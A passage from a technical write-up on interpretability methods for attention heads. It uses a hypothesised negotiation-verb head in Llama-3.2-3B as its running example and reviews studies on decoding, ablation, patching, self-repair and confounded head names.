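Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402, however many were disabled. About half of the improvement over the older methods came from comparing the passage with the rest of the text, which can also be done with attention weights alone. The other half came from including what the head writes. In two of the six models, including this output made little difference. In Gemma-3-27B it made the selection worse. Disabling 20 heads chosen by attention alone reduced the score to 0.118, while disabling 20 chosen by Logit-Contribution Scoring reduced it only to 0.369. Across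 all six models, including the output was still more reliable.

The result may be circular, because removing heads that support the answer is bound to weaken it. Gema and colleagues responded to this objection by disabling the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which had almost no effect. They describe these as heads that support the answer from the wrong part of the text. But a head that reads the passage and pushes the output away from the answer also gets a negative score, and nobody would expect the model to do worse without it.

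Tests on other tasks are more convincing. Disabling the selected heads left arithmetic and the recall of well-known facts close to normal, but it reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on questions that combine several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on questions that require tracking an object through a story. The pattern was less consistent elsewhere. These heads mattered more than those chosen by the older attention method or at random in 6 of 12 combinations of model and task.

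### Looking at a word and writing it

Because the QK and OV matrices are separate, a head can attend to "sell" and write something unrelated to selling. It might write that the word is a verb, that someone is asking a question, or that the word came four tokens ago. Its heat map would look the same as that of a head that writes "price" and "deal".

Conversely, a head could attend to the colon after a speaker's name or the full stop at the end of an offer and write words about bargaining, if earlier layers had gathered that information there. The head that writes "cities" after "Korea: Seoul; Japan:" cannot be attending to the word "city", because that word is not in the prompt. A search for heads that attend to task vocabulary would miss such a head, even though it may be more closely involved in the task than L1H3.

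### Applying the methods to L1H3

A researcher using the logit lens on L1H3 would decode its output at selected positions in many bargaining dialogues, such as each price and the last token before a reply. They would then check the top ten tokens against a fixed list of words such as "price", "deal", "bargain" and "sale". Some dialogues should contain none of the listed words, so that copying cannot produce a match. It also helps to decode the head on recipes or news reports, and the other 23 heads in the layer on the bargaining dialogues. If half of those heads also produced a listed word occasionally, a few matches for L1H3 would do little to distinguish it from them.

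Bargaining is harder to describe in one word than the tasks Yang and colleagues studied. "City" describes the task of finding a capital quite well, but no single word covers deciding whether to accept $8 for a charger. Yang and colleagues note that it is unclear whether their findings extend to tasks without simple verbal descriptions.

An Attention Lens for L1H3 would need to be trained on general text. If it were trained only on bargaining dialogues, it could do fairly well by predicting common bargaining words regardless of what the head wrote. To check for this, one could apply the lens to L1H3's outputs on unrelated texts. If it still returned "price" and "offer", the words would be coming from the lens.

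The method in *Head Pursuit* would measure how much of L1H3's output a list of negotiation words can reconstruct. The same number of random verbs would give a baseline. Fifty random directions in a residual stream of about 3,000 dimensions would account for less than 2 percent of the variation, but real word vectors resemble one another, so the baseline for verbs could be much higher.

Logit-Contribution Scoring could link the verbs to the price the buyer offers. If the buyer offers $8 and might have offered $10, the researcher would replace $u_y$ with $u_{8}-u_{10}$, because raising both prices' scores equally would not change the choice between them. The researcher could then compare the contributions from "sell" and "pay" with those from other verbs. Of the methods in this section, this one comes closest to testing the claim that attention to negotiation verbs influences the bargaining.

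All four methods are weakest on a head as early as L1H3. Its output passes through the MLP of its own layer and 26 more layers before reaching the output matrix. Elhelo and Geva's results for early heads suggest that L1H3 may well write features that only later layers can use, so an unreadable list of tokens would not show that the head is unimportant.

A readable list could also mislead. In Gemma-3-12B, Logit-Contribution Scoring selected several heads in layer 0 that activation patching did not identify as important. Gema and colleagues suggest that the scores may reflect support for the answer that never reaches the output, or that other heads may have compensated when the researchers patched one head at a time. They could not tell which explanation was right, and the same doubt would apply to a high score for L1H3.

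Llama-3.2-3B uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score the output, which is a further complication. If L1H3 copied part of the embedding of "sell" to the position of a price, the logit lens could return "sell" as the top token. That would be a correct reading of the vector, but it would not show that the head makes the model more likely to output "sell", because later layers might use the copied information for something else or not at all.

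## Testing a head by removing or replacing its output

Decoding L1H3's output can suggest what the head writes, but only an intervention can show whether the rest of the model uses it. The researcher changes the head's output while the model runs and measures how the model's preference between prices shifts. The interpretation of the result depends on the kind of change.

### Ablation

In ablation, the researcher removes the head's whole output and lets the model continue. If the buyer then prefers a different price, something in that output affected the preference. It could be information about the verbs or about any other token the head attends to.

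The simplest replacement is zero, but this can disrupt later layers, which were trained with the head's usual output. If part of that output is the same on every text, zeroing removes it along with the part that varies. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many texts, so it removes only the part that varies.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that even the average can be the wrong neutral point for a particular question. If, to use invented numbers, a neuron has the value 6 when the model reads a true statement and 4 when it reads the matching false one, a value of 5 would carry no information about truth. Setting the neuron to zero on a true statement moves it past the "false" value, to a point five times as far from neutral as that value is. On a false statement, zeroing strengthens the existing signal. The average over a whole dataset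 depends on what the dataset contains, so it may not be 5 either.

Ablating many components at once can create behaviour that the full model lacks. GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and earlier research traced this to a circuit, a set of heads that suppresses the repeated name. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tried prompts that also repeat "Mary", where suppressing the repeated name should fail. With three mentions of Mary, the full model favoured "Mary" by 1.23 in log-probability, while the circuit alone, with everything else mean-ablated, favoured it by 3.17. The ablation had cut the paths that carried information about the repeated "Mary" to the circuit, so the circuit could only suppress "John". A test that kept only L1H3 and a few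 similar heads could go wrong in the same way.

### Blocking attention to chosen words

Ablation cannot show whether L1H3 depends on attending to the listed verbs. To test that, the researcher sets the head's attention scores for those verbs to minus infinity before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later tokens. The head still produces output from the other tokens, but it can no longer attend to the verbs.

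*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) compares blocking with removal. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. If "vintage cars" appeared earlier, the head attends from a second "vintage" to "cars" and makes the model more likely to predict "cars" next.

In one task, the models saw ten letter sequences labelled "Foo" if they repeated a pair (X H X H) and "Bar" if they were random, then had to label a new one. Crosbie and Shutova took the 3 percent of heads that showed the induction pattern most strongly. They either mean-ablated these heads or blocked only the attention that made up the pattern. As a control, they removed random heads from the same layers, in the same numbers per layer. The table gives the accuracy in percent, where guessing would score about 50:

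| | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Induction heads removed | 51.5 | 72.5 |
| Induction pattern blocked | 58.7 | 61.2 |
| Random heads in the same layers removed | 79.7 | 84.1 |

On all the pattern-recognition tasks, blocking the pattern in InternLM2-20B hurt performance more than removing the heads did. In Llama-3-8B, blocking it in 3 percent of heads always hurt performance less than removing those heads. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads depend on their specific pattern.

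The softmax may be another reason why blocking a head's attention to a word can do more harm than removing the head's output. The attention weights must still add up to 1, so the blocked word's share moves to other tokens, and the head outputs information from those tokens instead. That information may be misleading, whereas mean ablation replaces the output with a generic average. To separate the two explanations, the researcher can block other words that receive a similar amount of attention.

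The effect of blocking a token in L1H3 depends largely on the attention sink. In the earlier example, a head gave 0.50 of its attention to the start marker and 0.18 to "sell". Blocking "sell" multiplies every other weight by 1/0.82, so the start marker rises to 0.61 and receives most of the freed attention. If the marker's value vector is short, the head then adds little misleading information.

### Activation patching between matched prompts

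Activation patching tests whether a head carries a particular piece of information. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, saves the head's output from one run, and uses it to replace the same head's output in the other. Anything the prompts have in common stays the same.

Suppose the listing price is $15 and the seller says either "I could sell it for $9" or "I could ship it for $9". In the first sentence $9 is the new asking price, and in the second it is only the cost of postage. The buyer's reply begins "I'll give you $". Let $m$ be the log-probability of "8" minus that of "12" as the next token. The effect of inserting L1H3's output from the "sell" run into the "ship" run is then

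$$\text{restored share}=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{ship}}}{m_{\text{sell}}-m_{\text{ship}}}$$

If $m$ is 1.5 with "sell", −0.5 with "ship" and −0.3 after patching, the head restores 0.2 of the 2.0 difference between the verbs, or 10 percent.

Patching is worth running in both directions because the results can differ. Suppose two heads carry the same information and either one is enough. Inserting one head's "sell" output into the "ship" run may restore most of the difference, but inserting its "ship" output into the "sell" run may change almost nothing, because the other head still supplies the information.

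Both prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run corresponds to a position in the other. This method has an advantage over zero ablation because it inserts an output that the head produces on ordinary text.

### Attribution patching

Patching every head separately takes many runs. For the 672 heads of Llama-3.2-3B at 100 token positions, it would take 67,200. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes how much $m$ would change with a small change to each head's output:

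$$m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{ship}}\;\approx\;\left(h_{\text{sell}}-h_{\text{ship}}\right)\cdot\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}\right|_{\text{ship}}$$

Here $h$ is the head's output at one position. The formula multiplies the difference between the two outputs by the gradient of $m$ in the "ship" run. It is exact if $m$ depends linearly on $h$.

The error can be large when the head's output affects a later softmax. Suppose a later head chooses between two tokens, and patching would raise one token's relative score from −6 to 0, which would raise its attention weight from 0.002 to 0.50. The softmax is almost flat at −6, so the gradient-based estimate is a rise of only about 0.015. Since L1H3's output passes through 26 more layers of attention, errors of this kind are a real possibility. Attribution patching is best for deciding which heads to patch properly.

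### Huang's audit of head ablation

All these methods work only if the code changes the right numbers inside the model. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that an existing program for zeroing attention heads did not change the right ones, and measured the consequences in GPT-2 small.

In GPT-2 small, each attention layer multiplies a 768-entry vector by its output matrix. Each of the 12 heads fills 64 entries of that vector, and head 3 fills entries 192 to 255. The result also has 768 entries, but each can contain contributions from all 12 heads. The program zeroed entries 192 to 255 after the multiplication, so it removed part of every head's contribution. It raised no error because the vector has the same length before and after the multiplication.

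Huang compared the two versions on a copying task. GPT-2 reads four random words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and has to produce the fourth. Huang made 200 examples, using half to select heads and the other half for testing. Each of the 144 heads was scored by the drop in the log-probability of the correct word. The scores from the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and no head was in the top five for both. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001, again with no overlap in the top five.

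With the correct method, removing one of the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 nats on the test half, which reduces the word's probability by about a third. Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set. The average effect was 0.029 nats for the random heads and 0.051 for the layer-matched heads. None of the 1,000 sets in either control reached 0.412, which gives a p-value of 0.001.

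The layer-matched control matters here because four of the five heads are in the first two layers, and removing an early head might disturb everything after it. (One of the four is GPT-2's own L1H3, which is unrelated to the head in AgreeMate.)

To check for this, Huang measured the effect of the same heads on simple additions. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by only 0.139 nats, and about two thirds of the copying effect also appeared on arithmetic. Compared with random sets of heads, this difference had a p-value of 0.078. In a larger, preplanned run with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the selected heads were clearly more important for copying than for arithmetic (p = 0.001).

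Arithmetic was a weak comparison because GPT-2 small got none of the sums right and gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.0006. Removing a head could have little effect here even if that head would be important to arithmetic in a model that can add. A better comparison would be a task that the model performs well and that has nothing to do with copying. Huang also used only zero ablation, so part of the 0.412 nats could come from removing the heads' constant output.

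### When removing a head seems to do nothing

If the outcome does not change after an ablation, the code may not have worked. In PyTorch, for example, a hook that changes a copy of a layer's output but doesn't return it has no effect. Huang's program checks that it zeroes exactly the intended slice and leaves the rest unchanged, and that removing the hook restores the original output. Another useful check is to remove all 24 heads of the layer. If the probabilities stay the same to the last decimal place, the hook isn't working.

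The outcome measure can also hide a real effect. GPT-2 scored zero on arithmetic, so its accuracy could not fall further. On the copying task its accuracy was 99.5 percent, and removing or replacing a head's output could make the model much less confident without changing its answers. Similarly, if a buyer always offers $8, its confidence in $8 could fall from 95 to 60 percent without changing its offers, but log-probabilities would show the drop.

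Even with a working hook and a sensitive measure, other components may compensate for a missing head, an effect researchers call self-repair. They measure it by comparing the head's direct effect, which is what it adds to the answer's score without passing through later layers, with the total change in the score when they remove the head. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right token but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

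In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter language model while it completed factual statements. When they removed layers in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than before. In other cases, late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's score lowered it less.

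Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same self-repair for single heads on general text, mostly in later layers. The amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Part of the repair came from the normalisation before the output matrix, which rescales the residual stream to a standard length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the rescaling magnifies what is left. On average this made up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, a figure they present as a rough guide. They advise against zero ablation because it can distort the length most.

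Removing a head can understate its role when other heads compensate. In the task with John and Mary, three heads in GPT-2 small normally copy "Mary" to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the score difference between the names changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

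Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by measuring each head's effect in the full model and again after removing the main heads, then ranking the heads by how much their effect grows. This ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Ablating heads one at a time scored 0.603, and attribution patching on the full model scored 0.650. When they instead removed three other heads whose loss did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the main heads.

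Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of this apparent repair occurs because a later component constantly opposes an earlier one in proportion to its signal, not because the later component responds to damage. When the signal disappears, so does the opposition, and the result looks like repair. They tested this in four instruct models that judge statements true or false, by reducing the main signal in steps instead of deleting it. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of these opposed the signal.

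Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Rushing and Nanda measured all kinds of text and divided by the head's direct effect, while Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and chose components that write words for "true" or "false". That choice could also favour opposing components. In the task with the names, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of self-repair to two opposing heads and reports that the backup heads work differently. Ahmad and colleagues examined ten heads in the same task and found that seven fit their straight-line account, all of them opposing. It therefore remains unclear how many true backups there are.

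This kind of self-repair is less likely to hide the effect of L1H3, because most of the evidence for it concerns later components that push directly towards an answer. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, and Rushing and Nanda mention, without a formal test, that heads attending to the previous token do not seem to be repaired. Duplication is a greater concern, because removing one head may change little if several pass on the same information. L1H4 and L1H5 share L1H3's keys and values, and Chatterjee and colleagues noticed other heads that attended to negotiation verbs.

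### STAR, the nearest causal study of bargaining

No published experiment has intervened on L1H3. The closest work on negotiation is *From Passive to Persuasive* (Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo, 2025), which describes a method called STAR. STAR uses attribution patching to find which of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B matter for a behaviour, then adds a vector to the residual stream at the chosen layer to strengthen that behaviour. For negotiation, STAR selected layer 2 for making counter-offers and layer 4 for strategic politeness.

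Chebrolu and colleagues chose each layer by adding up its head scores, then marked the strongest head in that layer without testing it separately. Their result therefore concerns layers rather than heads, although the early layers seem encouraging for L1H3 and the appendix includes scores for all 1,024 heads.

Their account of the negotiation results is also inconsistent. They report that attention in early layers had the strongest positive influence in all tasks, but also that middle-layer MLPs carried the dominant signal for negotiation. The selection rule adds up only head scores, so it could not have chosen a layer for its MLP. The selected layers may therefore be the most important for attention but not overall.

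The test sentences are a more serious problem. Chebrolu and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate short prompts with a desired and an undesired next word, and they print four examples for negotiation. Two are about bargaining. In one, a buyer asks whether $120 would be acceptable for an item listed at $150, and the reply "That's definitely" should continue with "possible". The other two test whether the model criticises an argument. One is about an article that blames crime on poor choices, and the desired word is "structural". The other is about a text claiming that everyone had the same chance, and the desired word is "unequal". We cannot tell how common such prompts are among the 64 in the full set.

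Even the bargaining examples test whether the model accepts an offer, not whether it makes a counter-offer. The prompt that should lead to "possible" also differs from its counterpart in both wording and prices ($150 and $120 versus $300 and $250), so patching between them transfers all these differences at once.

Compared with only giving the model instructions, adding the vector raised indirect requests from 24 to 37 percent and the average improvement in price from 0.40 to 0.52 percent. STAR also did better than adding the same vector at every layer and every token, but that much larger change might do worse simply because it disrupts the model more. Showing that layer 2 is special would require a comparison with adding the vector at another single layer, such as layer 10. STAR's results support the idea that early layers can influence bargaining language, but they provide little evidence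 about any one head.

### A protocol for L1H3

The claim to test is that L1H3 passes on information from negotiation verbs and that this information affects the prices the agent offers. The outcome measure can be $m$, the log-probability of "8" minus that of "12" after "I'll give you $". The researcher should check that both numbers are single tokens and that the model assigns each a reasonable probability.

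The matched sentences should differ in one verb that changes what a price means, as in "I could sell / ship it for $9" and "Someone offered / owes me $9." A few hundred pairs with different items and prices would be enough to start. A sentence type is useful only if the verb clearly changes $m$ in the unmodified model, because otherwise there is no difference to attribute to a head. The researcher should choose the sentence types using one half of the pairs and report results from the other half.

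A second set of pairs tests whether the head is specific to bargaining. In "The shop opens / closes at 9. At 10 the shop is", the correct next word, "open" or "closed", depends on an ordinary verb. This should be easy for the model, which avoids the problem with Huang's arithmetic task.

The experiment then has these steps:

1. Check the hook. In Llama-3.2-3B, L1H3 fills entries 384 to 511 of the vector that enters the output projection of layer 1.
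2. Replace the head's output with its average over bargaining texts, and measure the change in $m$.
3. Patch the output between the two sentences of each pair, in both directions, from the verb onwards.
4. Block attention from all later tokens to the verb, in L1H3 only. Then block another word that receives about as much attention.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with each of the other 23 heads in the layer.
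6. Remove L1H4, L1H5 and any other heads that attend to the verbs, then repeat steps 2 to 4 for L1H3.

Comparing L1H3 with the other 23 heads controls for the layer, but it cannot give strong statistical evidence. Even if L1H3 has the largest effect of all 24 heads, the p-value is 1/24, about 0.04. The size of the effect and its confidence interval over the sentence pairs are more informative. One head out of 672 may well have a small effect, so the researcher should decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, for instance restoring 5 percent of the difference that the verb makes.

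| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Patching restores at least 5 percent, far more than for neighbouring heads; blocking the verb reduces the difference; the shop sentences hardly change | L1H3 passes on information from negotiation verbs that affects the price |
| The effect on the shop sentences is just as large | L1H3 passes on information about verbs in general |
| Ablation changes the price, but blocking the verb does not | L1H3 matters for some other reason |
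| Patching restores clearly less than 5 percent in both directions, even after step 6 | L1H3 has no meaningful role in how these verbs affect the price |

The last result would count against the claim if the hook works and the whole confidence interval lies below 5 percent. Even then, L1H3 might attend to "sell" and "offer" as strongly as AgreeMate's heat maps show.

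## When the name given to a head does not match what it tracks

Even if L1H3 did pass on information from "sell" and "offer" that affected the price, "negotiation-verb head" might still be the wrong name for it. Matched baselines can control for word frequency and distance, but bargaining verbs also tend to occur with prices and with "you", often near the start of a speaker's turn. A head that responds to any of these features can look as if it responds to the verbs.

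In the charger dialogue, "sell", "offer", "pay" and "give" appear in a transactional sense eight times. In six of these cases, the same clause contains "you" and a dollar price, so a head that attends from prices to the preceding verb, whatever its meaning, would highlight many of the same words.

Consider two descriptions of L1H3. In the first, it attends to transaction words from any later token. In the second, it attends from a price to the nearest verb before it, whatever the verb means. The table shows how much attention each description predicts for the word in italics:

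| Invented sentence | Transaction word | Verb near a price |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialogue: "I can *offer* you $6." | High | High |
| Ordinary dialogue: "I'd *pay* $9 for it." | High | High |
| Ordinary dialogue: "Does the cable *work* well?" | Low | Low |
| Designed: "Many shops *sell* umbrellas." | High | Low |
| Designed: "She *found* $8 in a drawer." | Low | High |

A thousand more sentences like the first three would not help decide between the descriptions. Real dialogues contain exceptions, such as "I won't have to pay for shipping" in the charger dialogue, but these exceptions are less common and may be unusual in other ways too.

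### Alam's audit of bias heads

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) investigates a similar problem with heads that supposedly cause social bias. It audits DiffHeads, a method by Han and colleagues for finding such heads. A model plays a role and answers questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, either directly or after reasoning step by step. An answer counts as unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines to. DiffHeads scores each head on the unfair and fair answers separately, then selects heads that score high only on the unfair ones. Alam applied the method to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 60 questions.

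Unfair answers also tend to be short, because naming a group takes fewer words than explaining a refusal. To test whether the heads' scores depended on length, Alam ignored the fairness labels and compared each head's scores on long and short answers. Across all heads, this long–short difference correlated with the unfair–fair difference at −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. The correlation is negative because heads that scored higher on unfair answers tended to score lower on long ones. Results from Qwen with a milder role and only direct answers also pointed to length. The correlation there was −0.970, and the ten heads whose scores rose most on unfair answers were the same ten whose scores rose most on short ones.

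Alam then tested the length explanation with an experiment. The model answered the same questions under two new instructions, one asking for a choice with a detailed explanation and the other for a single short sentence. The aim was to get long unfair answers and short fair ones, which the original data lacked. Alam kept the ten selected heads fixed. (The number of usable answers suggests that this experiment used only Qwen.) Over all four prompts together, the heads' score still correlated with length at −0.758. Within each prompt, the correlations were very different:

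| Prompt | Correlation with length | Correlation with "unfair" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.68 | +0.78 |
| Step by step | +0.22 | +0.62 |
| Detailed explanation | −0.28 | +0.39 |
| One short sentence | −0.03 | +0.73 |

With the short-sentence prompt, answer length explained only 1 percent of the variance in the score. That result is not decisive by itself, because these answers averaged ten tokens and varied little in length. The comparison between prompts is more convincing evidence that the head does not simply respond to length. In Alam's regression, the prompts with the shortest answers (about 10 tokens) and the longest (about 384) both raised the score, while the detailed prompt (about 165) lowered it.

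Across the four prompts, which prompt the model received explained 64 percent of the variance, compared with 52 percent for length and the fairness label together. The prompts differ in wording, instruction placement and answer format, so we don't know which difference matters.

The score correlates with unfairness under every prompt (last column of the table), which seems to support the original name, but a head that responds to group words could also produce this correlation. Alam's labelling rule counts an answer as unfair only if it contains a group word. Short refusals usually don't contain one, because they tend to say that the trait has nothing to do with gender or race. With the short-sentence prompt, the label and the presence of a group word agreed in 59 of 60 answers, a correlation of 0.95. A head that responded to the word "women" would therefore get almost the same score as one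 that responded to prejudice. Alam measured this overlap only for the short-sentence prompt. Longer refusals may name the groups more often, which would make it easier to tell whether a head responds to group words or to prejudice.

A correlational control can show that a label is confounded, but it cannot identify the confound and can suggest the wrong one. All of Alam's correlational checks pointed to answer length, and Alam predicted that the experiment would confirm it. Only deliberately changing the length of the answers showed that the length explanation was wrong.

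If a surface word is part of a label's definition, observation alone cannot show whether a head tracks the label or the word. For example, if a researcher defines the language of negotiation by a list of 20 verbs, a head that attends to negotiation and a head that attends to those verbs will look the same in ordinary dialogues. To tell them apart, the researcher needs offers that contain none of the verbs ("Eight dollars and it's yours") and uses of the verbs that have nothing to do with bargaining.

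Ablation does not necessarily confirm that a head's name is right either. In Alam's tests, removing the selected heads did not make the answers fairer, and a positive control showed that the procedure could detect such effects. Removing one selection of heads in Llama seemed to lower the share of unfair answers by 12.7 percentage points, but 31 percent of the answers had become unclassifiable. Similarly, a buyer that stopped making offers after an ablation might just be producing broken text.

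### What designed contrasts can settle

Even so, a researcher can often write text that separates the competing explanations, and the results may support a narrower or more accurate name for the head. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* for heads that earlier researchers had linked to factual answers.

Each original prompt contains a false statement, for instance that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, followed by the start of the same sentence for the model to complete. Two late heads in GPT-2 favour the true answer. When Campregher and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the false word by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 5,274 of 10,000 prompts, up from 412. Ortu and colleagues had called such heads factual recall heads and suggested that they suppress the copying of false statements.

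The heads might also suppress copying in general. Both explanations fit the results from the original prompts, because the word available for copying is always false. Campregher and colleagues therefore replaced it with the true answer. If the heads suppressed only false answers, strengthening them should have done little harm. Instead, GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 70 percent of the time when the heads' attention was made ten times as strong. "Copy suppression", the name other researchers had already given one of the two heads, fits this result better.

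A second split of the data also suggests that much of the apparent factual recall may have been copying from the subject of the sentence. In 62 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject already contained the right answer. With the heads' attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 answered 71 percent of these prompts correctly, but only 23 percent of the others.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* gives examples of the kind of designed prompt that would suit L1H3. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 plan and run experiments on heads that other researchers had already analysed. To test whether a head from the task in which John gives a drink to Mary responded specifically to giving, the agent wrote "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", which keeps the two names but has no verb of giving. Another prompt replaced the people with a company and a client.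 They also found that Claude had memorised the published account of this task, so the agent's success is little evidence of how well it reasons, but the prompts are still good models. For L1H3, one would keep the price and "you" and change the verb, then keep the verb and change the rest.

### How far a name extends

A name that fits one kind of text may not fit another. Campregher and colleagues also sorted their prompts by the type of answer, such as a place, a language or an organisation. In GPT-2, the main heads' influence varied between types, but each head consistently favoured either the true or the false answer. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, two heads (L18H10 and L24H5) favoured the false answer for some types and the true answer for others. Their average effects over the whole dataset were close to zero, so a search of the pooled data could easily have missed them.

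Campregher and colleagues suspect that heads become more specialised as models grow, but a comparison of two models from different families cannot establish this. Still, L1H3 might attend to "offer" when people haggle over a charger but not when they negotiate a salary.

Some heads do what their published names describe only part of the time. Haklay and colleagues checked a head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had called a previous-token head. In 150 examples of general text, the previous token received the most attention only 42 percent of the time. That is probably far above chance, so the name has some basis, but readers would expect much more regular behaviour from it. A report on L1H3 could likewise state how often a negotiation verb receives the most attention.

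The reading position, meaning the token from which attention is measured, can change which heads get a name. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text, by how much each head attends to the part of an image that a question is about. They used 12 versions of the ranking. Rankings from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. The typical overlap was 84 with a different collection of images, 55 with a different type of question, and 49 when they measured attention from different tokens, for instance from the words of the question instead of the last token of the prompt. Some of L1H3's neighbours might also look more like negotiation heads from another reading position.

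Kadir and Sonntag then compared each set of 100 heads with random sets from the same layers. In one test, they forced the heads to attend to either the correct or a wrong part of the image, and measured how much this changed the probability of the right answer. None of the 12 sets did significantly better than its random sets. The selected sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17, while individual random sets scored between −0.34 and 0.84. Earlier studies had compared their heads with only one random set, which could have scored almost anywhere in the wider range. However, Kadir and Sonntag used a very strong intervention, and their pilot with a weaker one suggested that several of the selected sets might do better than random.

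The second test, which blocked the heads' attention to the image, gave clearer results. Two of the selected sets had a larger effect than any of the 250 random sets they were compared with. Both came from rankings that measured attention from the words of requests like "Find the truck." Blocking image attention in the 100 heads that attended most to images overall had practically no effect. A ranking by attention can therefore find heads that the model needs, but a large amount of attention doesn't show that the model needs a head.

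### What L1H3 would have to do to earn its name

A head's name should identify which tokens the head attends from and to, and on what kinds of text researchers have confirmed this. If two descriptions fit equally well, the name should include only what they have in common. The name should also make clear whether it describes the head's attention or the head's effect on the model.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows why different kinds of evidence need to be kept apart. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing five heads damaged calculations with clock times much more than it damaged other tasks. Restoring the leading head's normal output within the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage. These results do not establish that the head makes the model add or subtract times.

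To test this, Quirke moved the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but the corresponding rise was 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The head's output therefore seems to carry general context from the prompt rather than an instruction to add. Quirke gives no confidence intervals for either figure, and ran the full set of controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Even so, the example shows that a head can matter for a task without having the role its name suggests.

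For L1H3, three names are worth considering:

| Name | What L1H3 would have to do |
|---|---|
| Verb near a price | Attend from a price to the verb before it about equally in "found $8", "dropped $8" and "paid $8", but less to a noun in the same place |
| Transaction word | Prefer "sell", "pay", "sale" and "payment" to other words of equal frequency at the same distance, with or without a price, in news reports as well as in haggling |
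| Negotiation verb | Prefer "offer", "accept" and "refuse" to other verbs, including "sell" in "Many shops sell umbrellas"; do so even when no money is involved, as when people divide up chores; and attend more to "offer" in "I offer" than in "my offer" |

More than one description may be partly right. To measure how much each contributes, a researcher can combine two verbs with two objects and compare the head's scores from the object to the verb, before the softmax. With invented scores, the result might look like this:

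| | "$8" | "guides" |
|---|---|---|
| "She paid ..." | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| "She found ..." | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Here the transaction verb adds 1.1 to the score and the price adds 0.6. The score would still be higher for transaction words without a price, so the head could keep its name if the pattern held for many verbs and objects. If the verb changed the score only before a price, "transaction verb before a price" would be a more accurate name.

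The charger dialogue has a few natural contrasts of this kind. In "consider a price of $10" and "I can do 7", verbs not specific to trade come before prices. If L1H3 attends only weakly from those prices to "consider" and "do", it probably tracks more than whether a verb is near a price. Chatterjee and colleagues do not say whether these two verbs are among those L1H3 ignores.

"Transaction word" seems to be the most specific label likely to fit L1H3, since a second-layer head has little context for recognising a bargaining move. The test that uses one word in two senses would show whether even that label fits.

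## Comparing a head before and after fine-tuning

If L1H3 deserves a name such as "transaction-word head", we still need to establish whether it acquired that role before or during fine-tuning. Attention patterns show only part of what fine-tuning can change in a head. Chatterjee and colleagues relied on them when they inferred that fine-tuning had not affected L1H3, whose attention pattern was the same in all their models.

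### Three ways fine-tuning can change a head

What a head adds to the residual stream depends on its QK matrix, its OV matrix and the vectors it reads. Training can alter any of them:

- If the QK matrix changes, the head attends to different tokens.
- If the OV matrix changes, the head writes something different from the tokens it attends to.
- If earlier layers change, the head receives different inputs. Its attention and its output can then both change, even if its own weights stay exactly the same.

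A head's attention matrix doesn't depend on its OV matrix. Suppose L1H3 gives "sell" a weight of 0.67 both before and after fine-tuning, but training has doubled the length of the vector it writes from "sell". Both heat maps would show the same weight for "sell", although the verb's contribution had doubled. Fine-tuning could also change later layers so that they use an output they didn't use before. The head would then affect the model's behaviour more, even though the head itself hadn't changed.

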